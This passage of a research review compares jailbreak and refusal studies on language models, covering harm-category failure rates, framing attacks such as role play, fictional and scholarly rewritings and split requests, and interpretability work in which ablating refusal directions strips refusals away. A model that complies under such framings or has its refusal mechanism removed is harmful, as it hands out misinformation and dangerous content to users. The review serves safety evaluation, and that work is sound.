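The study tested only misinformation, so these rates can't show whether models are weaker in that category than in others. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, compared five harm categories, with 80 prompts in each, on 12 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Pal took harmful instructions from AdvBench and HarmBench and placed them inside published jailbreak templates. In ten of the 12 models, the attacks succeeded more often for both cybercrime and fraud than for either misinformation or material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

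Misinformation was not an especially weak category in Pal's test, even though the prompts were instructions rather than questions. Pal suggests that safety training may include more examples about misinformation and weapons than about fraud and cybercrime, but can't rule out other reasons, such as how obviously harmful the prompts look. AdvBench dates from 2023 and HarmBench from 2024, so developers may have trained their models on similar requests. They had much less opportunity to train them on local rumours from 2025.

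The table sets the four tests side by side.

| Test | What the misinformation prompts ask for | Result on misinformation | Result on other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Whether a claim is true | 4.3% of responses unsafe | 40.0% unsafe on sexually explicit content |
| Jindal and colleagues | Whether a claim is true, followed by several turns of pressure | 3.0% of conversations defective | 14.1% defective on sexual content |
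| Khan and colleagues | An article asserting a false claim | 63% to 83% of articles written, depending on the country (Llama-3.3-70B, in English) | Not tested |
| Pal | Compliance with a harmful instruction inside a jailbreak template | Lower attack success than fraud and cybercrime in 10 of 12 models | Fraud or cybercrime usually highest |

### Whether models share a profile

A model's profile is its set of failure rates across several harm categories. If the same categories had the highest failure rates in every model's profile, an evaluator could identify them by testing a few models and concentrate on them when testing the rest.

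There is some evidence that models share the same weak spots. Jindal and colleagues report that sexual content was the worst category in all seven of their models. Within misinformation, Khan and colleagues found that every model they tested complied least often for claims about North America. In Pal's study, cybercrime and fraud took the top two places among four categories in ten of 12 models. If the order were random in each model, they would do so one time in six, or in about two models. The difference is too large to be chance, even if Pal singled out that pair after seeing the results.

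However, all 12 models received the same 80 prompts in each category. If the fraud prompts happened to sound less alarming than the misinformation prompts, fraud would look worse in every model. The common profile would then result from those prompts and might disappear with a different set. Repeating the test with independently written prompts for the same categories would show whether the profile persists.

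Some individual models also depart from the common pattern. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often on fraud prompts (76%) than on cybercrime prompts (53%), while some other models did worst on cybercrime. The safest models' failure rates hardly differ between categories. Gemini-2.5-Pro failed on 9.2% of cybercrime prompts and 8.1% of weapons prompts, a gap well within the sampling error for 80 prompts.

A natural way to compare two profiles is to correlate them, but five categories give only five points. The usual confidence interval for a correlation r across n points comes from Fisher's transformation,

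z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of r = 0.9 across n = 5 categories, Fisher's z is 1.47, with a standard error of 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86, which corresponds to correlations between 0.09 and 0.99. Two profiles with an observed correlation of 0.9 could therefore be almost perfectly correlated or almost unrelated. With ten categories, the interval would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.98. Both intervals assume that the categories are a random sample of possible harms, but people don't choose policy categories at random.

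Models with the same profile across harm categories can still change rank from one category to the next. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of models changes across risk categories. The study tested Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 on 8,877 adversarial queries in seven categories, none of which is misinformation. Kimi-K2.5 still had the highest unsafe rate in six of the seven. If the worst model in each category were picked at random, one of the four would be worst in six or more categories only about 0.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was worst in the remaining category, sexual and vulgar content, at 32.1%. Most of the changes in ranking must therefore be among the three models other than Kimi-K2.5.

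Kimi-K2.5's consistency across categories might have more to do with how the queries were framed than with their subject. Yang and colleagues made the adversarial queries in every category with the same 21 transformations, which included role play, nested stories and encoded text. A model that handles role play badly will therefore fail more often in all seven categories, even if it refuses plain requests in each.

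Contreras's results include some larger changes in rank. Grok 3 ranked 13th overall, but its lowest score in any domain was 40.9%, so it must have scored at least that on privacy and impersonation, where the average was 24.3% and the best model scored 45.5%. That domain had only 22 prompts, though, so some of Grok 3's advantage could be luck.

### Hard categories and weak models

Contreras's data allow a rough separation of hard categories from weak models. There are 200 scores, one for each of 20 models in each of ten domains. Contreras reports two analyses of variance, one comparing domains (F = 37.37, with 9 and 190 degrees of freedom) and one comparing models (F = 1.68, with 19 and 180). The share of the variation that each accounts for is

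share = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

where df₁ and df₂ are the two degrees of freedom. This gives 64% for domains and 15% for models. The remaining 21% is a mixture of chance and whatever is peculiar to one model in one domain.

The 64% reflects how much harder some domains were than others, and it would be just as large if a model's score in one domain had no bearing on its score in any other. To see whether weak models are weak everywhere, we need to look at the other 36%. Differences between the models' overall averages make up 42% of it (15 out of 36), compared with the roughly 10% we would expect by chance if scores in different domains were unrelated. The 42% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.35 between two domains.

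In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, unsafe rates vary more between models than between harm categories. The seven category averages range from 18.3% to 23.6% unsafe, while the four models range from 11.7% to 30.1% on the same queries. The two studies use different models, languages and policies, and whether category or model makes the bigger difference also depends partly on how hard the test-writers made each category.

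The correlation of 0.35 suggests that Contreras's weaker models tended to be weaker in several domains at once. It is probably an underestimate, because scores from so few prompts are noisy. But misinformation contributes little to the correlation, because the models' misinformation scores varied so little, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points compared with 24.9 for sexually explicit content. Requests for false articles should separate models better, since the models that Khan and colleagues tested complied often and at different rates. However, they report results for only four models and measured no other kind of refusal, so their study can't be used to test whether those rates correlate with other refusal failures.

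## Experiments that keep the harmful goal and change the framing

Khan and colleagues asked for false news articles, while Pal put harmful instructions inside jailbreak templates. The two studies differ in both subject and wording, so either could explain a gap between their failure rates. In a matched experiment, researchers ask each model for the same harmful goal both directly and in another form, then compare how often it fails. Only the form changes, so a consistent difference must come from the form.

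A frame might also make a model less strict about everything. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) checks for this by pairing every harmful request with a harmless request that has the same topic, grammar and output format, then putting both into the same role-play frames. If the model refuses fewer requests of both kinds, role play has lowered its general strictness, but if refusals fall only for the harmful requests, the frame has probably obscured the harm. The study uses these pairs mainly to trace what role play changes inside a model. Most other framing experiments have no harmless counterparts, so their results can't distinguish lower strictness from a failure to recognize harm.

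### Literary and scholarly rewritings

In April 2026, Galisai and colleagues reported a matched experiment on 31 models. They took harmful requests in 15 hazard categories from AILuminate, a benchmark by the engineering consortium MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite them in five forms: a cyberpunk tale, a bureaucratic text, a text with its meaning scattered in fragments, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each rewritten prompt includes a scholarly task, such as interpreting the text, and a complete answer would contain the harmful material.

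The models failed on 3.84% of the original requests. On the rewritten requests, the failure rate ranged from 36.8% (the memoir) to about 65% (the theological debate). Only the tale is mainly narrative, and the most effective form, the debate, isn't a story. So the overall increase is better evidence about indirect requests in general than about fiction. Each rewriting also changes several things at once, including the vocabulary and the task, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them matters.

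The paper has small inconsistencies that don't affect its main finding. It gives the failure rate on rewritten prompts as both 55.75% and 55.14%, and the increase as both 51.9 and 51.3 points. Its list of models includes GPT-5.4 Nano, which has no result, and leaves out MiniMax M2.7, which has one.

The scoring is a more serious concern. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to label a response unsafe when in doubt, and the judging template includes the response but not the original request. An essay interpreting a strange text is more likely to leave a judge in doubt than a plain refusal is, so the rule probably inflates the increase somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for 50 points.

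Failure rates rose in every hazard category. The highest rate on rewritten prompts was 68.99%, for advice about elections, followed by 66.2% for non-violent crimes, 62.4% for defamation and 60.3% for violent crimes. Misinformation isn't one of the 15 categories. Elections and defamation are probably the closest to it, but a request for election advice doesn't necessarily ask for a false claim. Galisai and colleagues also grouped the hazards into three broad risks. The rates were 57.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 56.5% for cyber offence and 54.7% for harmful manipulation. These are almost equal, so rewriting doesn't seem to work especially well on requests to mislead people.

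Models that failed on rewritten requests about one subject usually failed on those about others. The published figures for 30 of the models give a correlation of about 0.94 between failure rates on rewritten requests about defamation and about violent crime. As in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, both sets use the same forms, so a model susceptible to those forms would do badly on both subjects. The correlation doesn't show that a model weak on plain defamation requests is also weak on rewritten requests about violence.

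For some models, the failure rate still depends on the subject of the request. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 31.0% of the rewritten requests about elections and 34.8% of those about financial advice, but on only 2.2% of those about violent crime and none of those about indiscriminate weapons. Mistral Large, by contrast, failed on at least 90% of both the election and the weapons requests.

Anthropic's models failed on 16.7% of rewritten prompts, the lowest rate of any developer. OpenAI's and Alibaba's Qwen models failed on about 42%, and several developers' models failed on more than 65%. Models from the same developer could also differ widely. OpenAI's ranged from 22.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 59.5% for the open-weight GPT-OSS 20B.

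Plain requests would not have revealed these differences. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had the largest increase in failure rate, 72.5 points, to 74.1%, which implies that it failed on only about 1.6% of the original requests. The same subtraction gives about 2.7% for Anthropic's models, so a tester who used only the original requests might have judged Kimi K2.5 slightly safer than them. Across a larger set of models, scores on this benchmark do correlate with scores on plainly worded benchmarks, but direct failure rates this close to zero barely distinguish one model from another.

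### Role play compared with other phrasings

Xie and colleagues compared role play with other ways of rewording a request on eight models from 2023 and 2024. Role play changed the compliance rate by −4 to +30 percentage points, with an average of about +11. Adding technical terms, with no story or character, raised it by about 13 points on average. Misrepresentation, one of five persuasive rewordings, raised it by about 45 points.

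The order was different in some models. Role play raised Mistral-7B's compliance from 67% to 97%, more than any persuasive rewording did. GPT-4o's compliance rose only 5 points under role play but 65 points under misrepresentation. A model can evidently resist one indirect form of a request and comply with another, so a single role-play score is a poor measure of susceptibility to framing in general. These models are now old, and Xie and colleagues used only one kind of role play.

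*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to deflect attention from a claim by using a rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the person who made it. The requests covered 80 claims, some true, some false and some matters of opinion, and used seven framings, none of which was a story.

The stated purpose strongly affected how often two of the models refused. GPT-5.5 refused 33% of the plain requests, 100% of those from someone who claimed to be running a political campaign, and none of those that asked it to act as a debate coach preparing examples for students. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 38%, 85% and 0.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.3 rarely refused under any framing. Whether the claim was true made little difference. The four models together refused 27.1% of requests about true claims and 25.5% of those about false ones.

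Kanke concludes that refusal depends on the structure of the request and hardly at all on the claim. For misinformation, that would mean a request's framing could matter more than the falsehood in it. But the truth of a claim matters differently here than in a request for a false article, because deflecting attention from a false claim doesn't spread it. Claude refused most often when the claim was true (54.3%) and least often when it was contested (38.7%), which Kanke describes as the reverse of what a content-sensitive filter would do. The pattern may be sensible, though, because helping someone evade a true claim is arguably more misleading than helping them evade a disputed one.

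### Fictional requests for health misinformation

The most direct test of fiction and misinformation together comes from Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In November 2025 they gave six public chatbots 90 requests for false health claims on six topics, including a supposed link between vaccines and autism. Thirty requests were direct, 30 relied on a character and 30 used a fictional setting. Two reviewers read every response and agreed on all of them, counting a response as a failure only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

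| Platform | Direct | Character | Fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Fictional framing raised the failure rate on every platform that failed at all. Gemini refused or corrected every direct request but wrote the false claim for nearly every fictional one. In the 2023 version of the test, Google's chatbot had produced health disinformation in response to direct requests. Its handling of direct requests has since improved, but either the improvement never extended to fictional requests or it did and was later lost.

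The three platforms that failed on direct requests also failed on most fictional ones. Across all six platforms, the correlation between the two failure rates is about 0.62, but with so few data points the 95% interval runs from −0.38 to 0.95. Modi and colleagues tested only misinformation, so the correlation doesn't show whether the weakness extends to other harms.

Grok failed less often with a character than with a direct request, but more often with a fictional setting. A benchmark that combines characters and fictional settings under "role play" would hide this difference.

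The results also reflect the platforms as much as the models. ChatGPT and Copilot ran closely related OpenAI models, yet one never failed and the other failed on 25 of 30 fictional requests. The difference might come from the model version, the standing instructions or the filters that each company adds. The platform with no failures in 30 requests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

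### Indirect requests without fiction

If models fail under fictional framing because of something specific to fiction, then indirect requests without fiction should cause far fewer failures. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compares indirect requests of this kind with direct ones. The experiment divided each of 100 harmful AdvBench requests among two to four statements, none of which contained the whole request, and ended with a neutral question asking the model to put the statements together. In the control condition, the original request appeared word for word, followed by the same question.

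All 15 models had a safe rate of 100% in the control condition. When they had to infer the goal, the average safe rate fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on how the statements fitted together. These figures come from prompts with no other text. In longer prompts, Fu and colleagues placed the statements among passages from books, and the average fell to about 42%. The short prompts are a cleaner comparison because some of the books may have been fiction.

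The models could generally follow the statements. When Fu and colleagues gave three of them harmless goals divided in the same way, the models worked out the goal at least 95% of the time. On the short prompts, GPT-OSS 120B's safe rate rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 92% at high effort, so some of the failures at low effort were avoidable.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the separate statements could include technical details that the original request did not. The model therefore sometimes only had to summarise harmful material that the user had supplied, which a developer might reasonably treat as less serious than providing it from scratch. The scoring was lenient, however, because it counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 5.

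*SciIntBench* (2026) found a similar effect with a simpler change. Its prompts ask for help with research misconduct, including fabricating and falsifying data, and models complied more often when the wording was covert rather than overt. The size of the effect again varied by model, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about as often under both wordings, while GPT-4o refused much less often when the wording was covert.

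The same developers tend to do well or badly across these kinds of indirect request. The table compares closely related models from three studies. "Goal left to be inferred" is the average over the three arrangements of statements in the short prompts.

| Developer | Direct health misinformation (Modi and colleagues) | Fictional health misinformation (Modi and colleagues) | Rewritten requests, 15 hazards (Galisai and colleagues) | Goal left to be inferred (Fu and colleagues) |
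|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% (Sonnet 4.5) | 9% (Sonnet 4.6) | 19% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 0% (GPT-5.1) | 0% (GPT-5.1) | 30% (GPT-5.4) | 28% (GPT-5.1) |
| Google | 0% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 93% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 73% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 65% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | 63% (Grok 4) | 83% (Grok 4) | 77% (Grok 4.20) | Not tested |
| Meta | 47% (Llama 4) | 80% (Llama 4) | 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Not tested |

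Of the five developers, the two with the lowest rates on fictional misinformation also have the lowest rates on rewritten requests about other harms. The other three have high rates on both. With only five developers, the same two would rank lowest on both one time in ten by chance. Still, we would expect this agreement if poor handling of indirect requests caused both results.

Performance on direct misinformation is a less reliable guide to how models handle rewritten requests. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had a 0% failure rate on direct misinformation, yet they failed on 9% to 73% of the rewritten requests. A model that fails on direct misinformation seems more likely to fail on indirect requests, but passing is only weak evidence that it will refuse them.

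### Percentage points and odds

To find out whether fiction or indirectness is especially effective for misinformation, we have to compare increases across categories that start from different rates. Percentage points can mislead here. Suppose a model fails on 2% of direct fraud requests and 8% of direct misinformation requests, and a fictional frame has exactly the same effect on both, multiplying the odds of failure by 20. The odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, so if p is the direct failure rate and k the multiplier, the new rate is

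p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

This gives a failure rate of 0.40 / 1.38, or about 29%, for fraud and 1.60 / 2.52, or about 63%, for misinformation. The rate has risen by 55 points for misinformation and only 27 for fraud, even though fiction has no special connection with misinformation in this example. The difference arises because the misinformation requests were already closer to the point where the model complies.

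If each prompt's discrimination is 1, multiplying the odds by 20 adds about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) to the difficulty of every prompt in the item response model. If misinformation had a special connection to fictional framing, the multiplier would be larger for misinformation than for other categories.

Fu and colleagues published failure rates by harm category, averaged over all models and prompt lengths. The multipliers below come from those rates.

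| Category | Requests | Goal stated | Goal inferred | Increase in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and intrusion | 28 | 2.3% | 67.4% | 65 | 88 |
| Illegal activities | 39 | 1.9% | 46.7% | 45 | 45 |
| Harassment and bullying | 11 | 3.0% | 38.0% | 35 | 20 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 8.9% | 52.6% | 44 | 11 |

Failures rose in all seven of the study's categories, including the three not shown. The failure rate for misinformation rose by more percentage points than the rate for harassment, and by about as many as the rate for illegal activities. The odds of failure rose less for misinformation than for either of the other two. Neither measure suggests that misinformation is unusually sensitive to leaving the goal unstated.

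The multiplier for misinformation is very uncertain because it is based on only nine requests. The direct failure rate of 8.9% represents about 36 failures in 405 responses, 45 for each request. A single request that most models complied with could have produced nearly all the failures. Without it, the direct rate might be close to zero and the multiplier several times larger. Averaging over models with very different failure rates also tends to make a multiplier look smaller than it is within any one model.

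Comparing odds also assumes that a frame that works the same way in every category multiplies the odds by the same amount in each. This may not be true, so a difference that appears in both percentage points and odds is better evidence of a special connection than one that appears in only one of them.

### When fiction changes the harm

A matched experiment depends on the goal staying the same when the form changes, as it does for many harms. If a character in a story explains how to break into a computer network, the explanation works just as well for a reader who ignores the story. Someone could likewise copy the con artist's phishing email from the earlier table and send it unchanged.

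A false claim is different, because the harm usually depends on someone asserting it, and novelists don't assert what their characters say. So a model that refuses to write a false article but agrees to write a novel whose hero believes the same claim isn't necessarily inconsistent.

It is reasonable for models to be less strict when a request is clearly fictional. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that models refused some harmless creative prompts. In some cases, a model responded only after the researchers stated that the content was fictitious. Training models to ignore such statements would make them less useful to writers.

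But a fictional form can also leave the assertion intact, as in the story about the reporter. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) describes a user who asks for stories that sound true and then for help making fake news believable to the neighbours. Qwen3-4B, a small model, treated this as creative writing and did not refuse. The user had said who was meant to believe the fake news, so calling it a story did not change the harm. Stories can also mislead without containing a passage that could be copied out, and Modi and colleagues point out that real health disinformation often takes the form of stories.

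Frames other than fiction can also change the harm. When Kanke asked models to act as a debate coach, refusals almost disappeared, but between 89% and 99% of the responses named the fallacy they were demonstrating. Someone could delete the label and use the text, but the response as written teaches the reader to recognise the fallacy. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had models generate misinformation under three framings and found that asking for more manipulative text could make the result more shareable but less credible.

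Failure rates are therefore harder to interpret for fictional misinformation than for fictional fraud. A judge that counts every story containing a false claim will overstate the rate. Modi and colleagues counted only claims that the response presents as fact, but a judge applying that rule to fiction has to decide when a character's claim qualifies. A tester can avoid most of this difficulty by asking for stories that contain a complete article or post and scoring that text as if it stood alone. The goal is then the same with and without the fictional framing, so the tester can compare the increase in failures under fiction with the increase for a phishing email or a set of instructions.

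## Evidence from inside the models: recognising harm and refusing

A failure rate doesn't show why a model writes a false news article, or a usable phishing email inside a story. The model may not recognise the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model themselves and record what happens inside it as it reads a request, which can help them tell the two explanations apart.

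### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer updates the list using information from earlier tokens. Google's Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that several of these studies use, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer.

A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. To find a refusal direction, researchers usually record the activations just before the model begins its answer, average them over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

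r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

They then change the activations while the model is running and see what it does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation x, and ablation removes the part of x that lies along the direction. If r has been scaled to length 1,

steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r)r

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Ablation would turn a harmful request's activation of (4.5, 3) into (0, 3). Steering with α = 4 would turn a harmless request's activation of (1, 3) into (5, 3), whose first number equals the harmful average.

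Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction of this kind mediates refusal. According to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), removing the direction reduces refusal of harmful requests, and strengthening it can make a model refuse harmless ones. If all refusals depend on one direction, anything that weakens it should cause failures across subjects and framings.

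The method is a limited test of that idea because Arditi and colleagues treated many kinds of harm as one class, so they could not have seen differences between them. The harmful requests in such a comparison are also usually the ones the model refuses, so the direction may reflect both recognising harm and refusing.

A refusal can often be predicted before the model writes anything. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to do this from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They used it on seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, to skip a slower check whenever the classifier's confidence was high. But the internal state makes refusal likely, not certain. When the models chose their words much more randomly than usual, with ten attempts per prompt, they gave at least one coherent non-refusal to between 14.5% and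 38.2% of the prompts they would otherwise have refused.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat, using 32 prompts of each kind and 32 harmless ones. Six kinds concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that the model can't fulfil or understand, such as those that treat it as a person, and the last is over-refusal.

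Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). In Gemma, the similarities ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues call 0.4 to 0.6 typical and conclude that refusal involves several distinct directions. But the harm categories were much closer to each other than that. The directions for crime and hate speech had a similarity of 0.92, and the direction for inappropriate topics scored 0.81 and 0.86 with those two. Low similarities were mostly between refusals on safety grounds and refusals for other reasons, such as 0.13 between general harmful requests and incomplete requests.

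Some of the similarity comes from the method, because most of the directions are computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. But when Joad and colleagues recomputed directions from new prompts in the same category, the similarity was about 0.98 or 0.99, so the small differences between harm categories are probably real.

When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma strongly, it refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions they used. They compare this to a single control knob, but the directions can hardly differ in effect once the model refuses almost everything. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

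Ablation is more informative. When Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 100% to zero on prompts about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% to 45% of prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety. Refusals of several kinds of harmful request therefore seem to depend on something in common.

Joad and colleagues infer that refusals share a core and also have parts specific to each kind. The evidence for this seems weaker than their main table suggests. In the table, no single category's direction removed more than 14% of Gemma's refusals, while one drawn from all 11 kinds removed 81%. But the appendix gives 81% as the best run of a different recipe, which selected short questions that the model had clearly refused. Directions from the simple mixture removed 46% on average. The choice of prompts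 also made a large difference within a single dataset, where the direction from one selection removed 76% of refusals and the direction from another removed 2%. So when one category's direction doesn't affect refusals in another, the reason may be the choice of prompts, and the categories could still share a mechanism.

Joad and colleagues also looked for the shared core with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The shared core is large, but it has fewer than 800 features, not the nearly 900 that they report as appearing in all 11 lists.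 In each of the three layers they examined, the two least similar lists share between 731 and 787 features, and a feature on every list must be on both of those.

None of the 11 kinds is misinformation. However, SORRY-Bench, the source of four of them, has topics on fake news and conspiracy theories, so some misinformation prompts were probably among the many used to find the "inappropriate topics" direction. One of the shared features is labelled "Disinformation & defamation", which suggests that some requests for disinformation activate the same features as other harmful requests. This is evidence against the idea that models never recognise misinformation as harmful.

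The label isn't strong evidence, though. GPT-4 proposed it after reading the 20 prompts that activated the feature most, and it gave some other features unrelated labels when their prompts came from a different dataset. The refined label refers to smears without evidence, which are openly malicious, whereas a request for an article about a false claim may contain nothing that sounds harmful. Harmful-sounding words can affect whether a model refuses. In an example from Joad and colleagues, the model refused a question about destroying evidence of a crime on safety grounds. When they kept the question's structure but removed the words that indicated a crime, the model asked for clarification instead.

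Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its hidden instructions. Silencing the 250 features most associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals to reveal the instructions at 100%. Silencing 250 features associated with questions about hidden instructions cut refusals of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. The same procedure could test whether misinformation has its own mechanism. If silencing the features associated with misinformation reduced only refusals of misinformation, and silencing those associated with fraud reduced only refusals of fraud, the two kinds of refusal would depend at least partly on different features.

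Separate features could still lead to a shared final step. Khindkar and Povarova prefer the explanation of two separate refusal circuits, because the two sets of features had different effects at different layers. But at the latest of the three layers they tested, silencing the features for harmful requests also weakened refusals to reveal hidden instructions, which fits a shared final step as well. Each comparison used only 10 to 20 prompts, too few to settle the question.

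They also found that part of the refusal signal controls wording. When they added the direction for harmful requests to the activations for questions about hidden instructions, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but phrases about harm or danger rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The list of phrases included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase reflects more formulaic language. A change along a refusal direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is more or less likely to refuse.

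### Harm first, then refusal

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model has to represent the harm, and that representation has to affect the answer. Khindkar and Povarova cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness is represented mainly at the last token of the request, and refusal at the tokens that follow it, just before the answer. HARC similarly found separate directions for harm and refusal in two open models.

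In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether recognising harm leads to refusal. For seven categories of harmful request, they identified the features that contributed most to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All seven categories shared seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama. Suppressing these shared features made the models answer harmful requests in every category, and did so more effectively than suppressing category-specific features. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had little effect.

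Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the common features as refusal features and the specific ones as harm features. When they suppressed the harm features, refusal feature activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features, each 100 times larger, reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that features specific to each kind of harm feed into a smaller set that produces refusal. If so, a model could fail on misinformation because its harm features for that subject are weak, even if its refusal features work well.

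Yeo and colleagues also examined requests disguised to look harmless. They used GPT-4o to rewrite these requests so that the harm was explicit, and kept only the requests that the model refused when the harm was explicit. The table shows how much less active each set of features was when the request was disguised.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, when the model complied | 73% lower | 40% lower |
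| Harm features, when the model complied | 49% lower | 10% lower |
| Refusal features, when the model did not comply | 18% lower | 10% lower |
| Harm features, when the model did not comply | 30% lower | 5% lower |

In Llama, the disguise seems to have weakened refusal but left most of the harm signal intact. In Gemma, both signals fell, so a single explanation won't fit both models. The labels are also partly an assumption, because "harm features" are defined only as the features that not every category shares.

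In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues left a harmful request unchanged and added a phrase containing words such as "fictional" or "satirical". This reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one example from Gemma, most of the fall came at the word for fiction, and suppressing the harm features after that had much less additional effect. Calling something fictional may therefore stop the harm features from activating the refusal features. However, the phrases also contained other words and came from a method that searches for text likely to prevent refusal, so this is weak evidence about ordinary stories.

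### Where role play intervenes

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* examined the same two steps with a more controlled design. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on the matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests described earlier. The harmful requests came from AdvBench (520) and HarmBench (400). Each of the four role-play frames gave the model a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The scenarios were an academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security-testing exercise and the analysis of a historical case, rather than novels or short stories.

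Averaged over the frames, refusal fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% on plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, to between 0% and 10.4%. The researchers then looked at requests that a model had refused when they were plain and did not refuse inside the frame. They measured how far the model's activations still separated these requests from their harmless counterparts. Let r be the average difference between the harmful and harmless activations for plain requests, and let δ be the same difference inside the frame. The score is

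score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along the original direction as it was without the frame, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The researchers calculated the score at the tokens of the request, where it represents recognising harm, and at the tokens that introduce the answer, where it represents refusal.

On AdvBench, the score in the later layers of the three models that could be compared was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. So the models' activations had separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, but little of that difference remained by the start of the answer, where refusal normally forms. The paper reports a similar pattern with role-play prompts that another system generated automatically.

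The gap between the two scores somewhat overstates the case, because some of it would appear from the order of the text alone. Activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In these frames, some of the instructions come after the request, so they can weaken the signal at the start of the answer but not at the request.

The signal at the start of the answer was also weak when the model still refused, with scores of 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the fall from 1 therefore happened whether or not the frame prevented refusal. The score fell further, to about 0.1, when the model complied, but the low score isn't enough to explain the compliance.

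For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short standing instruction that the framed requests lacked, so the frame wasn't the only difference between them. Gemma had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

When the researchers added back the difference in activations that the frame had removed at the start of the answer, the models refused again in every case at the best settings. When they removed that difference from plain requests, models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. These results probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers tested on the same requests they had used to find the difference.

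Shifting the activations towards their average without the scenario also reduced harmful compliance on new AdvBench requests, by between 13 and 72 percentage points depending on the model. But the same change raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. At least in those models, it seems to have worked largely by making them refuse more in general. A developer couldn't use it as it stands to make a model refuse harmful role play and still allow harmless role play.

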